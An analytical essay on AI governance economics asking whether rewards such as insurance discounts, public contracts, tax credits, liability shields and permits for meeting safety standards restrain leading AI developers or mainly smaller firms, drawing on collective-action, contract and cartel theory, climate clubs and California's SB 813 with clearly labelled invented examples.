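# Why selective incentives may bind smaller AI developers more than frontier leaders

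## Selective incentives and the developers they are offered to

A selective incentive is a benefit that goes only to those who contribute to a common goal, or a penalty that falls only on those who do not. Proposals for companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) include cheaper insurance, public contracts or tax credits for those that keep to a safety standard. Would such offers restrain the companies with the most capable systems, or would they mostly influence smaller firms, which have fewer other ways to get these benefits? Restraint here means forgoing or delaying a profitable step in training or release for the sake of safety.

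### Why safety is a collective action problem

Companies already have some reason to make their products safe, because customers pay less for products they distrust and courts award damages. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models one such incentive. Firms that build on another company's AI model bear costs when that model is unsafe, so the provider of a safer model can charge them more for access. But the paper leaves out catastrophic risks, where the private motive looks weakest. A disaster harms people who never bought anything from the developer, and courts cannot collect more in damages than the company has.

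A company that develops AI carefully bears the burden of that care itself. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three were at OpenAI, is an early statement of the problem. In their account, responsible development includes testing a system while building it, studying its likely social effects, and being willing to delay a release or drop a project. All of this takes money and some of it takes time, and the delay hurts a company more than the expense if the first to market gains a lasting advantage. If one company trims its safety work to go faster, its chance of finishing first rises and everyone else's falls, which gives its rivals a reason to trim as well. Once they have all done so, their relative positions are roughly what they would have been if nobody had, but every system is riskier. Another early model, *Mediating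 Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), has the same trade-off. In each round a team plays SAFE or UNSAFE, and SAFE both costs more and slows the team down.

With two companies the choice fits on one line. Let *a* be a company's payoff when both take care, *b* its payoff when it alone takes care, *c* its payoff when it cuts corners while the other takes care, and *d* its payoff when both cut corners. If it thinks the other will take care with probability *p*, then taking care is the better choice when

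$$p\,a + (1-p)\,b > p\,c + (1-p)\,d$$

A collective action problem exists when both companies prefer *a* to *d* but the inequality fails for each of them. This can happen even when both companies care about safety. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a version of the argument for general readers, says that companies may all prefer to release safe systems and still rush because they fear that someone else will get to market first.

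Outsiders can change the values in the inequality. More trust raises *p*, a reward for careful firms raises *a* and *b*, and a penalty for careless ones lowers *c* and *d*. Askell and colleagues did not claim that a race to the bottom was certain. They assume at least a moderate advantage to moving first, and they note that latecomers do better in many markets.

### What makes an incentive selective

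The term comes from the economist Mancur Olson, who tried to explain in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why people who share an interest so often fail to act on it. Once somebody supplies the common benefit, everyone in the group receives it, so each member does better by letting the others provide it. A member of a large group therefore needs a separate incentive to contribute. Olson wrote that this incentive must operate "selectively toward the individuals in the group", so that contributors and non-contributors are treated differently (quoted in Oliver, 1980, *Rewards and Punishments as Selective Incentives for Collective Action*). Oliver gives the examples of an arts fund that prints its donors' names in the programme and strikers who shun the people who keep working.

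A selective incentive works only if the provider can withhold it from those who don't contribute. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* defines a good as excludable when its supplier can restrict it to particular consumers. A good reputation for the AI industry is not excludable. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an incident at one weak firm reflects badly on all of them. Presumably, careless firms also share the credit when things go well. Knowledge about safety is not excludable either, once it is public. The law professor Yonathan Arbel (2026) writes in *Catalytic Regulation* that a lab that publishes a breakthrough in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, cannot stop its competitors from using it. An insurer, by contrast, can easily restrict a premium discount to particular firms.

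Seven kinds of benefit come up for AI developers. Most are still proposals.

- Compute access: Askell and colleagues suggested early access to the newest generation of computing power.
- Insurance terms: insurers can price each firm's risk individually, refuse cover, or make cover depend on set safety practices, as Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, describes.
- Public contracts: Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits before they buy AI for fields such as health and defence, and Arbel proposes priority in procurement for firms that lead on safety.
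- Partnerships and memberships: the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, which ARI's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) cites (ARI is Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group). They count as selective only if a firm must meet a standard to get one.
- Tax credits: ARI's *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025) would refund 25 percent of qualifying safety and security research, provided that the firm publishes its findings and maintains a public scaling policy, a document on how it manages risk as its models grow.
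- Liability shields, which cut what a firm owes in damages if it met a stated standard: California's SB 813, which the governor signed in September 2026 and which the California State Senate describes as a voluntary framework for independent verification, offered certified developers a defence in injury and property suits in its April 2025 draft, according to the law firm Pillsbury.
- Permits: OpenAI and the think tank CNAS have proposed special zones with faster permitting for data centres, as Just Security reports. A safety condition on entry would make that a selective incentive.

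Shields are the most disputed of these incentives. Brundage and colleagues think that a broad shield in return for shallow audits would leave almost everyone worse off, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) gives a similar warning about blanket immunity in exchange for a certificate. According to ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, the Trump administration regularly blocks frontier model releases using criteria it has not specified. If that is right, a permit to release a model is already valuable, but companies have no published standard they can meet to earn one.

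### When a firm complies

Oliver wrote the decision to contribute as an inequality. Let *R* be the reward for cooperating, *N* the penalty for refusing, *C* the cost of cooperating, and *g* the extra common gain that comes back to the firm because of its own contribution. (In her version, *C* and *g* are averages over how many others might cooperate.) Cooperation pays when

$$R + N > C - g$$

If *g* is bigger than *C*, the firm takes care without a reward or penalty. This can be true of a large member of a small group, which then bears a disproportionate share of the cost. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics calls this the "exploitation of the great by the small". Other firms need a reward or penalty that covers the difference between *C* and *g*, and a dollar of either has the same effect on their decision.

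Rewards and penalties differ for whoever supplies them. Every complying firm collects the reward, so the supplier pays more as more firms comply, while a penalty never has to be imposed if every firm complies. Oliver concluded that rewards suit cases where a few cooperators are enough, and penalties suit cases where everyone must cooperate. Paying for an incentive is itself a contribution to the common good, so potential payers can free-ride on each other.

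For a firm weighing a safety standard against a benefit, *R* is not the face value of the benefit, because the firm may be able to get much of the same thing elsewhere. Write *B* for what the benefit is worth to the firm and *A* for its outside option, the best it can do without the benefit. *C* is the compliance cost, meaning everything the firm gives up by keeping to the standard, including audits, staff and delayed releases. Leaving *g* and penalties aside, the firm complies when

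$$B - A > C$$

Suppose insurance on good terms is worth $10 million a year to each of two firms, and meeting the insurer's standard costs each of them $4 million. The first firm has no other protection, so its *A* is zero, and it signs because the policy is worth more than the standard costs. The second could cover its losses from its own funds (self-insurance), which it values at $8 million. The policy is worth only $2 million more to it than self-insurance, which is less than the $4 million cost, so it declines.

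This is the core of the argument that rewards bind smaller developers more, and it concerns *A*. The inequality alone does not establish that conclusion, because *B* and *C* also differ between firms, and not always in the direction the argument needs. A tax credit that only offsets tax owed does little for a start-up with no profits, and a fixed audit fee takes up a larger share of a small company's budget. But a three-month delay to a release probably costs a leading developer far more money than it costs a firm with few customers. A developer with a strong outside option might therefore still comply if it values the benefit enough, and a developer with no outside option might refuse because it cannot afford to meet the standard.

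### Joining, changing and holding

The number of firms that sign up may be weak evidence that an incentive works, because joining is cheapest for firms that already meet the standard. They collect the benefit without changing what they do. ARI's tax credit tries to prevent this by requiring a firm's research spending to exceed the previous year's before it qualifies. A firm can also meet the letter of a standard without reducing the risk, and Brundage and colleagues warn that audits could become a checkbox exercise in this way.

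It is harder to show that selective incentives change what a firm does. In 2023 OpenAI publicly committed 20 percent of the computing power it had secured to a new safety team. By Arbel's account, the team received 1 to 2 percent, and ARI notes that OpenAI disbanded it less than a year after the announcement. The episode shows how far a firm's conduct can fall short of its public commitment, but it does not test selective incentives, because no reward depended on the pledge.

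From here on, an incentive "binds" a firm only if it keeps the firm to the standard once breaking it becomes tempting; getting the firm to join is not enough. Binding is much harder than recruiting because both terms in the participation condition can change after the firm joins. On the day a firm signs, *C* may consist of audit fees and a few salaries. In the week before a rival's launch, it also includes whatever market the firm would lose by waiting, and a benefit that comfortably exceeded the fees may fall far short of the new total. *B* changes too. Once a firm has received a one-off grant, it has nothing left to lose by walking away unless someone can claw the money back, whereas a premium discount that comes up for renewal every year still gives the insurer some leverage.

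*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a commitment problem in which even a company that wants to keep to a safety standard cannot credibly promise to do so without outside enforcement.

### Leading and smaller developers in late 2026

A leading developer is a company that builds models at or near the highest capability. Brundage and colleagues call a system "frontier" if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all leading developers as of late 2026.

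Frontier developers differ in wealth. Trout found in mid-2025 that Meta and Google's parent Alphabet each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Microsoft and Amazon did too, though wealth alone does not put a company's models at the frontier. OpenAI and Anthropic reached the frontier without an older business of that size.

Anthropic is the firm most likely to be misclassified. Trout grouped it with the small start-ups because it had annualised revenue of about $2 billion and its assets were mostly algorithms, brand and people. Even then, Trout noted, its revenue was growing aggressively, and it was valued at about $60 billion, compared with about $6 billion for Mistral. Any claim about "smaller developers" that relies on mid-2025 finances needs to be redone without Anthropic.

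The smaller developers, such as Mistral, Cohere and Imbue, are newcomers and firms with much less money, compute and revenue. Trout puts these three companies' annualised revenues at roughly $30 million, $100 million and under $10 million respectively. Those figures are more than a year old, but at the time Anthropic's revenue was already about twenty times Cohere's. Safe Superintelligence Inc. doesn't fit neatly into either group. Brundage and colleagues treat it as a frontier developer, but it does not prioritise releasing products, so its sales don't indicate how capable its systems are.

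Trout, who works for an AI insurer, comes closest in print to the view that rewards bind the firms with the fewest alternatives. Trout expects insurers to reliably reduce the risk that smaller firms cannot pay the damages they owe, but to do little about that risk at a developer with enormous assets. Arbel thinks rewards can redirect even labs with plenty of capital, because they change where the next team of engineers or cluster of chips goes. Others would instead use obligations for the leaders. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes binding federal rules for a handful of well-resourced frontier developers, where ARI thinks the most serious risks are concentrated.

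## The case that rewards bind the firms with the fewest alternatives

Trout's doubts about insurers' influence over rich developers also apply to other rewards. A leading developer with billions of dollars to spend can pay for its own losses, build or lease its own data centres, and manage without any particular customer. Its outside option, *A* in the participation condition *B* − *A* > *C*, is therefore high. A newcomer rents its computing power and has no long record to show an insurer or a public buyer, so its *A* is close to zero.

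The argument also depends on compliance being costly for the leader, mostly because of delay. A leader that holds back a new model for a month loses a month of sales, and some customers who try a rival's model in the meantime won't come back. A newcomer has fewer sales to lose and no lead to protect. This premise is questionable, though, because a start-up with six months of cash could go bankrupt while it waits, and a leading developer probably wouldn't.

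If both premises hold, a reward that changes a newcomer's behavior will not change the leader's plans. That is a problem for safety, because Brundage and colleagues expect the companies closest to the state of the art to be the first to build the riskiest systems. Two companies with identical values would still respond differently to the same offer if one had more to lose by waiting and less to gain from the reward, so the argument doesn't depend on leaders caring less about safety than newcomers do.

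### An invented example

Suppose any developer can earn a safety certificate by passing an audit and delaying its next model by a month. The certificate saves a newcomer $2 million on insurance and $8 million on cloud computing, and it wins the firm public contracts worth $5 million in profit. These figures, like the others in the table, are invented, and they measure gains over each firm's outside option, which is what it could have arranged without a certificate.

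| | Newcomer | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $100 million | $60 billion |
| Gain from the certificate | $15 million | $200 million |
| Cost of audits and staff | $5 million | $100 million |
| Cost of a month's delay | $3 million | $1 billion |
| Gain minus costs | $7 million | −$900 million |

The newcomer complies and the leader declines. The leader would comply only if the certificate were worth more than $1.1 billion to it, over five times its present value.

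If the standard no longer required a delay, the leader would pay $100 million for benefits worth $200 million, so it would join and come out $100 million ahead. But it would give up very little, since it would still release the model on the day it had planned. A programme with this standard could sign up every leading developer without delaying any model.

A shorter delay doesn't help much either. After paying for audits and staff, the leader has $100 million of benefit left to set against waiting, and at $1 billion a month that is enough for about three days. The newcomer has $10 million left, enough for more than three months at $3 million a month. (This assumes that each day of delay costs the same, which is generous if a rival is about to launch.)

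The newcomer's commitment also has a limit. The reward binds the newcomer only while the month's delay costs no more than $10 million, a little over three times what it expected when it joined. If a rival's launch pushed the cost higher, the newcomer would do better to release its model and lose the certificate.

### How the answer changes with size

The leader's costs are small for a company of its size, at less than 2 percent of revenue, but it declines because its benefits are even smaller, at 0.3 percent. For the newcomer, costs are 8 percent of revenue and benefits are 15 percent. The leader has 600 times the newcomer's revenue and about 138 times its costs, but only about 13 times its benefits.

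The general condition compares these rates of growth. Let *s* be a firm's size, measured as a multiple of the newcomer's revenue. Suppose the gain from a reward, net of the outside option, is *b* times *s* to the power *β*, and the compliance cost is *c* times *s* to the power *γ*. The firm complies when

$$b\,s^{\beta} > c\,s^{\gamma}, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad s^{\gamma-\beta} < \frac{b}{c}$$

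If benefits grow more slowly with size than costs do (*β* < *γ*), only firms below a certain size comply, and the largest are the first to stop complying. If benefits grow faster than costs (*β* > *γ*), only firms above a certain size comply, and the smallest are the first to stop. If the two grow at the same rate, size doesn't affect whether a firm complies.

In the example, *β* is about 0.4 and *γ* about 0.77, so a firm that is 10 percent larger gains about 4 percent more from the certificate and pays nearly 8 percent more for it. Benefits equal costs at a revenue of roughly $560 million, where each is about $30 million. Two invented firms are a poor basis for a curve, but this cut-off is far below the leader's revenue. On these numbers, the certificate would also be too weak an incentive for many firms that are clearly not leaders.

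A fixed cost pushes the other way. Suppose an accredited audit costs $5 million whoever buys it. A start-up with a tenth of the newcomer's revenue and a tenth of its benefits would gain $1.5 million from the certificate and owe $5 million for the audit, before it had delayed anything. The leader would barely notice the fee. If *F* is the fixed cost, the condition becomes

$$b\,s^{\beta} > F + c\,s^{\gamma}$$

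When *β* is smaller than *γ*, this inequality can fail for both the smallest firms, which can't cover the fee, and the largest, which won't accept the delay. In that case, any firms that comply are mid-sized.

Which firms drop out therefore depends as much on the standard as on the reward. The argument that rewards bind leaders less fails when the standard consists mainly of audits and paperwork, because these favour large companies. A standard that mainly requires firms to wait favours small companies, or at least those able to wait.

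Brundage and colleagues would ask more of the companies at the top. They describe four levels of assurance for audits, the top two of which aren't feasible yet. They recommend the first as a baseline for frontier developers in general and the second as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art. At the second level, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's own statements and examine risk across the whole company. Asking more of the leaders seems right if the most advanced systems are the most dangerous. In a voluntary scheme, though, it makes compliance costs rise more steeply towards the frontier, and unless the reward rises as steeply, it gives the leaders another reason to stay out.

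### Why the provider may not raise the reward

If $200 million isn't enough for the leader, the provider could offer more, but it would need to add just over $900 million. If it had to add the same amount to every certificate, the newcomer would also receive an extra $900 million, nine times its annual revenue, for something it had already agreed to do.

The provider could instead make a special offer to the leader, because anyone can see which company is larger. But outsiders can't easily see how much a delay would cost the leader or how good its alternatives are. Suppose the month's delay costs the leader either $500 million or $1 billion, and only the leader knows which. An extra payment of just over $400 million is enough if the cost is $500 million. An extra payment of just over $900 million is enough in both cases, but if the cost is only $500 million, the provider overpays by about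 $500 million, and the leader has no reason to tell it so. A provider with a limited budget may well choose the smaller offer and accept that the leader will sometimes refuse it.

Economists call this a problem of adverse selection: the party that receives an offer knows something about itself that the party making the offer doesn't. They call the hidden characteristic the receiver's "type". Martimort and Stole (2022), in *Participation constraints in discontinuous adverse selection models*, note that textbook treatments usually give every type the same outside option. A line of research that began with Lewis and Sappington in 1989 dropped that assumption. If *U*(*θ*) is what a firm of type *θ* gets by accepting and *Û*(*θ*) is what it gets by refusing, the provider can keep that type only when

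$$U(\theta) \geq \hat{U}(\theta)$$

The right-hand side now varies by type, so an offer that satisfies one firm may not satisfy another. *Participation constraints in adverse selection models* (Jullien, 2000) gives the most general treatment of the smooth case. In its model, the provider's best contract may exclude some types.

Martimort and Stole list an application that resembles the case of a leading developer. A customer of a network, such as an electricity grid, can sometimes pay a fixed cost to bypass it and supply itself. A heavy user is more tempted to do this because it can spread the cost over more electricity. Similarly, a developer that uses enormous amounts of computing power has more reason to build its own data centres than to accept a cloud provider's safety conditions.

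But Jullien found that the excluded types may lie in the middle of the range, so the theory doesn't imply that the largest or most capable firms always drop out. Whether a firm takes part depends on how its outside option compares with what the provider can profitably offer it, and a mid-sized developer with a generous backer might have a better outside option than a larger one without such a backer. Jullien's work therefore supports the part of the argument about alternatives much more than the part about size.

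### Why the largest firm may be the hardest to hold

Once a firm has joined, someone has to penalize it if it breaks the standard. Firms that quietly collude to keep prices high have the same problem. They can't go to court when one of them undercuts the shared price, so they rely on the threat of a price war. *Capacity Constraints, Mergers and Collusion* (Compte, Jenny and Rey, 2002) studies how well that threat works when firms differ in how many customers they can serve.

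Suppose a market has 100 customers, each willing to pay up to $1, and three firms that can serve 80, 20 and 20 of them at no cost. If all three charge $1 and share the customers in proportion to capacity, the largest firm earns about $67 per period. If it slightly undercuts the others, it can sell to 80 customers and earn almost $80 for one period. The smaller firms then start a price war, but together they can serve only 40 customers, so the largest firm can charge the other 60 the full price and earn at least $60 per period. Undercutting therefore gains it about $13 once and costs it about $7 in every later period. It will keep its price at $1 only if it values the next period's profit at two-thirds or more of this period's.

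With three equal firms that can each serve 40 customers, total capacity is the same but the incentives are very different. Each firm earns about $33 while the high price holds. A firm that cheats gains about $7 once and loses about $13 in every later period, so even a firm that values the next period's profit at only one-third of this period's will keep to the high price.

The general result has a simple form. Let *δ* be the discount factor, the value a firm puts on a dollar of profit in the next period relative to a dollar now. When the smaller firms together can't serve the whole market, and market shares stay constant, collusion can last if

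$$\delta \geq \frac{k_n}{K}$$

Here *k<sub>n</sub>* is the largest firm's capacity and *K* is total capacity, counting each firm's capacity only up to the size of the market. Compte and colleagues conclude that "the main problem for collusion is to prevent the largest firm from deviating". A larger share of capacity gives that firm more to gain by cheating and leaves its rivals less capacity to punish it.

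A safety agreement among AI developers could fail for the same reason. If the leader broke the agreement by releasing a model early, its rivals could rush out their own. That would worry the leader only if the rivals could take many of its customers, and they couldn't if they were short of computing power.

The result changes when the smaller firms have enough capacity to serve the whole market. Suppose the two smaller firms in the first example could serve 50 customers each. A price war could then push the largest firm's profit to zero, and the required discount factor would fall from about 0.67 to 0.44. Compte and colleagues show that in this situation total capacity matters but its distribution among firms does not, with each firm's capacity again capped at the size of the market. Several companies now build frontier AI models. If, for example, the others could together take over most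 of OpenAI's customers, the economic model would give little reason to think that OpenAI was especially hard to hold to an agreement.

Compte and colleagues apply their model to Nestlé's 1992 bid for the French water company Perrier. Nestlé had agreed to pass Perrier's Volvic source to the other large producer, BSN, which would have left two big firms of similar size. Competition authorities often favour this kind of remedy because it prevents one firm from dominating. They warn that it can also make it easier for the remaining firms to keep prices high together. Outsiders want firms to cooperate on safety but not on prices, so for safety the same result is a reason to prefer rivals of similar strength.

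However, the cartel result supports the argument about rewards only indirectly. In the model, firms punish each other, and their power to do so depends on their capacity. An insurer can withdraw a discount from the largest developer regardless of what its rivals can do. The result explains why leaders might ignore pressure from their peers, but it doesn't show whether they would ignore an outside reward, which depends on how much they would lose without it.

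### What climate clubs suggest about size and strictness

International climate policy has the same structure as the safety problem, with countries in place of companies. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015) models a group of countries that agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and put a tariff on all imports from countries outside the group. The tariff is a selective incentive, in this case a penalty. In one calculation, the carbon price is $25 a ton and every other high-income country is already in the club. The United States would then lose $8.2 billion a year by joining if there were no tariff, but would gain $44.1 billion a year with a 4 percent tariff.

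Nordhaus then simulated the choices of 15 regions under four carbon prices and a range of tariffs from zero to 10 percent. No region joined without a tariff. Across the 40 combinations with a tariff, South Africa joined least often, in 45 percent of cases. India joined in 53 percent, Brazil and Eurasia in 60 percent, and China and Russia in 63 percent. The United States joined in 70 percent, slightly more than the average of 68 percent, the European Union in 83 percent, and Canada in 88 percent.

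This order doesn't fit the argument that the largest players are the hardest to move. South Africa joined far less often than the United States or the European Union, though its economy is tiny beside theirs. Nordhaus explains the pattern of gains and losses mainly by how much carbon a region emits per unit of output and how much it trades. South Africa emits a lot for its output, so the carbon price is expensive for it. For AI developers, this suggests looking at what the standard costs a firm relative to its business, and how much of that business depends on the benefit. The hardest company to bring in could be a small one whose whole plan is to release quickly.

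Size could even make a player easier to bring in. In the simplest version of Nordhaus's model, a country with 10 percent of the world's output sets 10 percent of the ideal carbon price without any club, because it suffers 10 percent of the damage from its own emissions, while a country with 1 percent of output sets only 1 percent of that price. The country's share of the damage corresponds to the term *g* in Oliver's inequality, the part of the common gain that comes back to the contributor. A developer with a large share of the AI market would bear a large share of the damage if an accident turned the public against AI, so it might need a smaller reward, relative to its size, than the argument assumes.

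The simulations fit the argument's other half, about costly standards, much better. At a carbon price of $25 a ton, a 2 percent tariff was enough to bring in every region, but at $100 a ton, even a 10 percent tariff was not enough. Cutting emissions becomes much more expensive as the target price rises, while the cost of facing the tariff does not depend on the target, so at some point most countries prefer to accept the tariff. Nordhaus found that at medium tariffs, the average global carbon price was lower with a $100 target than with a $50 target because so few countries joined.

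A safety standard could fail in the same way. If the reward stays fixed while the required delay grows from two weeks to six months, firms will drop out, and total delay may shrink. The logic of the worked example applies here to every developer, not only to leaders. A provider that wants long delays has to offer a larger reward, or hardly any firms will keep to the standard.

Nordhaus also assumed that trade law would forbid outsiders from retaliating against the tariff. Nothing comparable would stop a large AI company from lobbying against a scheme that excluded it, and a large company can presumably lobby harder than a small one. This is one way the climate model may understate how hard the biggest players are to bind.

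### Developers that don't want what is on offer

Some developers may have no use for the benefit, unlike the firms discussed so far, which want it even if they could get something similar elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues point out that not every frontier developer sells to government agencies, and conclude that even very strong procurement rules are unlikely to deal fully with the risks from frontier AI. For a company like Safe Superintelligence, which puts little priority on releasing products, *B* is close to zero for a public contract, so the quality of its outside option doesn't matter.

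Insurance has a similar gap. Brundage and colleagues think insurers are most likely to reduce the risks of deploying and using AI systems, and less likely to reduce the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. A company that releases nothing has few customers who could sue it, so it has little need for insurance against deployment risks. They are also unsure how far market pressure can discipline an industry in which profits may be years away.

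A developer can keep a model beyond the reach of these rewards while still selling others. It could sell last year's model, with a certificate and a full insurance policy, while its own researchers use a much more capable one that no customer has seen. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover this internal use, because a model can cause harm without being released to the public. If a certificate covers only public releases, the company can collect the reward and train the next model as fast as it likes.

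These cases don't divide by firm size. An insurance discount or a public contract would give Safe Superintelligence almost no reason to change its plans, even though its low revenue makes it look like the sort of newcomer that rewards should influence most. But it needs computing power, so a safety condition on access to chips or cloud capacity might still affect it if it couldn't get them elsewhere without that condition.

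## The case that leading developers have the most to gain from rewards

In the invented example, the leader turns down a safety certificate because it is worth $200 million to the company but costs $1.1 billion, mostly because of a month's delay. Someone who thinks rewards suit leaders best would dispute those figures. A leader may gain so much from a safer industry that it needs little or no reward, and the example leaves out some rewards that are worth far more to a large company than to a small one.

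### Whether the largest firm would pay anyway

Olson's "exploitation of the great by the small" suggests that a leading developer might take precautions without any reward, because its own share of the common benefit can exceed the whole cost. Smaller developers then have little reason to contribute, because they already benefit from the leader's precautions.

Suppose a serious accident at any AI developer would turn the public against the technology and cost the industry $75 billion in profit. With 40 percent of the market, the leader would lose $30 billion. If a month of extra testing lowered the chance of such an accident by four percentage points, the leader would gain $1.2 billion on average, more than the $1.1 billion the delay would cost it. It would wait even if nobody offered it a certificate. The newcomer has one six-hundredth of the leader's business, so it would lose only $50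 million. Even if its own testing lowered the chance by as much, it would gain $2 million on average from a delay that cost it $8 million, so it would need a reward to wait.

This is hard to apply to AI because a leader that waits can lose its position as well as money. Suppose a rival is about to launch, and the month's delay now costs the leader $3 billion. Its gain from the extra testing is still at most $1.2 billion. The gain may even be smaller than before, because customers who leave during that month move to the rival's system, and if the rival tested less, some of the risk moves with them.

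Olson distinguished between inclusive and exclusive groups. In an inclusive group, such as a lobby, members welcome newcomers who share the cost. In an exclusive group, such as the sellers in a market, one member's gain is another's loss, and he thought cooperation there usually needs nearly everyone, because a single holdout can take the others' customers. AI developers belong to both kinds of group, since they all benefit if nobody has an accident but only one of them can have the best model.

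The argument depends on how long the effects of losing a lead last. If most of the leader's customers come back after a month, the delay costs it some sales and Olson's reasoning holds. If they don't, the largest firm also has the most to lose by waiting, and its large share of the common benefit may not make up for that loss.

### What a liability shield is worth

The certificate in the example brings cheaper insurance, cheaper computing and some public contracts. A liability shield would be different because its value depends on how much the firm could lose in court.

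The legal economist Steven Shavell explained why in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A firm is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay the damages a court could award. Let *L* be the harm from an accident, *W* the firm's assets, *x* what it spends on precautions, and *p*(*x*) the chance of an accident given that spending. If the firm must pay for any harm it causes, it chooses *x* to make this total as small as possible:

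$$x + p(x)\,\min(L, W)$$

A firm with $200 million in assets treats a $20 billion accident as if it would cost $200 million, since it can't lose more than it has. It therefore spends too little on precautions. Shavell also concluded that such a firm has less reason to buy liability insurance, because part of what it would be paying for is protection for its victims. (If that is right, the newcomer's $2 million saving on insurance in the example may be generous.)

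A complete shield is worth the damages the firm would otherwise expect to pay, which is *p* times min(*L*, *W*). Suppose each firm faces a 5 percent chance a year of a $20 billion judgment. The shield is worth $1 billion a year to a leader that could pay such a judgment, and at most $10 million a year to a newcomer with $200 million in assets. If the certificate included the shield and each firm released one model a year, the leader would now comply.

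| | Newcomer | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| Gain without the shield | $15 million | $200 million |
| Value of the shield | At most $10 million | $1 billion |
| Cost of audits, staff and delay | $8 million | $1.1 billion |
| Gain minus costs | At most $17 million | $100 million |

The leader was $900 million short and is now $100 million ahead. The shield is worth at least a hundred times as much to the leader as to the newcomer, while the rest of the certificate is worth only about 13 times as much. If benefits and costs follow the same kind of curve as before, firms now stop complying above about $100 billion in revenue, up from about $560 million.

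The leader comes out only slightly ahead, though. At a 4 percent chance of the judgment, the shield would be worth $800 million and the leader would decline again. It would accept only if the chance were at least 4.5 percent, and nobody knows the real figure for any developer. A leader that already takes reasonable care may also need the shield less than this calculation implies, because under a negligence rule a court makes a firm pay only if it was careless. For that firm, the shield mostly protects against the court's mistakes and the cost of the lawsuit.

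State law can raise or lower the value of a liability shield. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), California's AB 316, signed in October 2025, stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. Developers then have one fewer defense, so they should be willing to do more to get a shield.

The best reply to the shield argument is that a shield removes a reason to be careful. Suppose the leader could spend another $300 million a year on precautions the certificate doesn't require, cutting the chance of the $20 billion accident from 5 to 3 percent. Without a shield, it would spend the money, because the precautions would save it $400 million in expected damages. A complete shield would eliminate that saving, so it probably wouldn't spend the money. In effect, the shield makes the richest developer judgment-proof by law. Society gets a month's delay but loses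 the extra precautions, and the victims of any accident bear the loss.

### What SB 813 gives developers

California considered almost exactly this trade. Under the March 2025 draft of SB 813, private organisations approved by the attorney general would have certified AI systems as safe. Certification would have been a defence against claims for personal injury and property damage, except for intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a staff analysis of that draft, calls this "near total immunity" and says it would also have covered companies that used a certified system negligently. In one example, a company notices serious safety problems in a certified self-driving system and puts the cars on the road anyway. After a fatal crash, the victim's family could not have sued the company or the developer.

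The analysis makes the same objection about care. Once certified, a developer would have little economic reason to look for new risks or do more than the certificate required. Companies using its systems would have a reason not to look too closely, because knowing about a danger could help prove intentional misconduct. Certifiers competing for clients might also lower their standards. This problem seems worst with leading developers, since a shield worth $1 billion a year would make a lenient certifier very attractive to them.

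Industry groups opposed the draft despite the immunity it offered, which suggests that immunity might not easily win over leading developers. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the California Chamber of Commerce objected to vague criteria such as "heightened care", and the trade group TechNet preferred to rely on established standards bodies. But a trade group's position is weak evidence of what any one developer would accept, since its members may have hoped for protection on easier terms.

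In April 2025 the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the immunity with a rebuttable presumption of due care, meaning a court would have assumed that a certified developer had been careful unless the evidence showed otherwise. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) shows that the bill then stalled in committee from May 2025 until January 2026. By June 2026 the liability defence was gone. It does not appear in the list of provisions in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026).

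The law that the governor signed on 9 September 2026 gives developers no shield from liability. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text, under which an audit that follows standards the state has identified is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI, so a court can consider the audit and still find against the developer. The law doesn't require any developer to have an audit, and failing to meet a standard does not by itself make a developer liable. The state has until January 2028 to set the criteria for the organisations it will recognise as expert auditors.

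This protection may not add much to what developers already had. During the debate over the 2025 draft, the Consumer Attorneys of California argued that courts could already consider whether a defendant had followed industry standards. In the invented example, the leader would comply only if the certificate were worth another $900 million to it, so an audit would have to reduce its expected damages by 90 percent. An audit is unlikely to do that if a court is free to reject it as evidence.

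### Grid connections, permits and antitrust protection

A rich company can pay its own damages, but it needs others to issue its building permits and approve its grid connections. If a leading developer forgoes rewards like these, its alternatives may be little better than a newcomer's. Texas paused grid approvals for data centres in August 2026. If such a pause applies to every applicant, a company can't get connected sooner by offering to pay more for electricity.

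These rewards also grow with the size of a company's plans. Suppose the leader is waiting to connect a data centre that would earn it $300 million a month in profit. If a safety certificate moved the connection forward by more than three months, the extra profit alone would more than cover the leader's $900 million shortfall. A newcomer that rents its computing power has no data centre to connect, so it would benefit only if cloud prices fell. OpenAI's proposal for special zones with faster permitting suggests at least one leading developer values this kind of help.

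However, a well-funded leader can often avoid one state's queue by building in another or by generating its own electricity on site. These alternatives take time and may cost more, but they limit what the leader will give up for a place in the queue. States that want the investment may also be reluctant to turn a large developer away over a safety standard, and the incentive isn't selective if every applicant eventually gets a connection.

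Electricity is also an odd reward for restraint, because the leader would delay one model by a month and then be able to train the next one sooner. Once the data centre is running, the state loses most of its leverage unless it is prepared to cut off the supply, which it probably isn't. A permit that has to be renewed every year would give the state more lasting leverage than a one-off approval, though it would also make investors nervous about building there.

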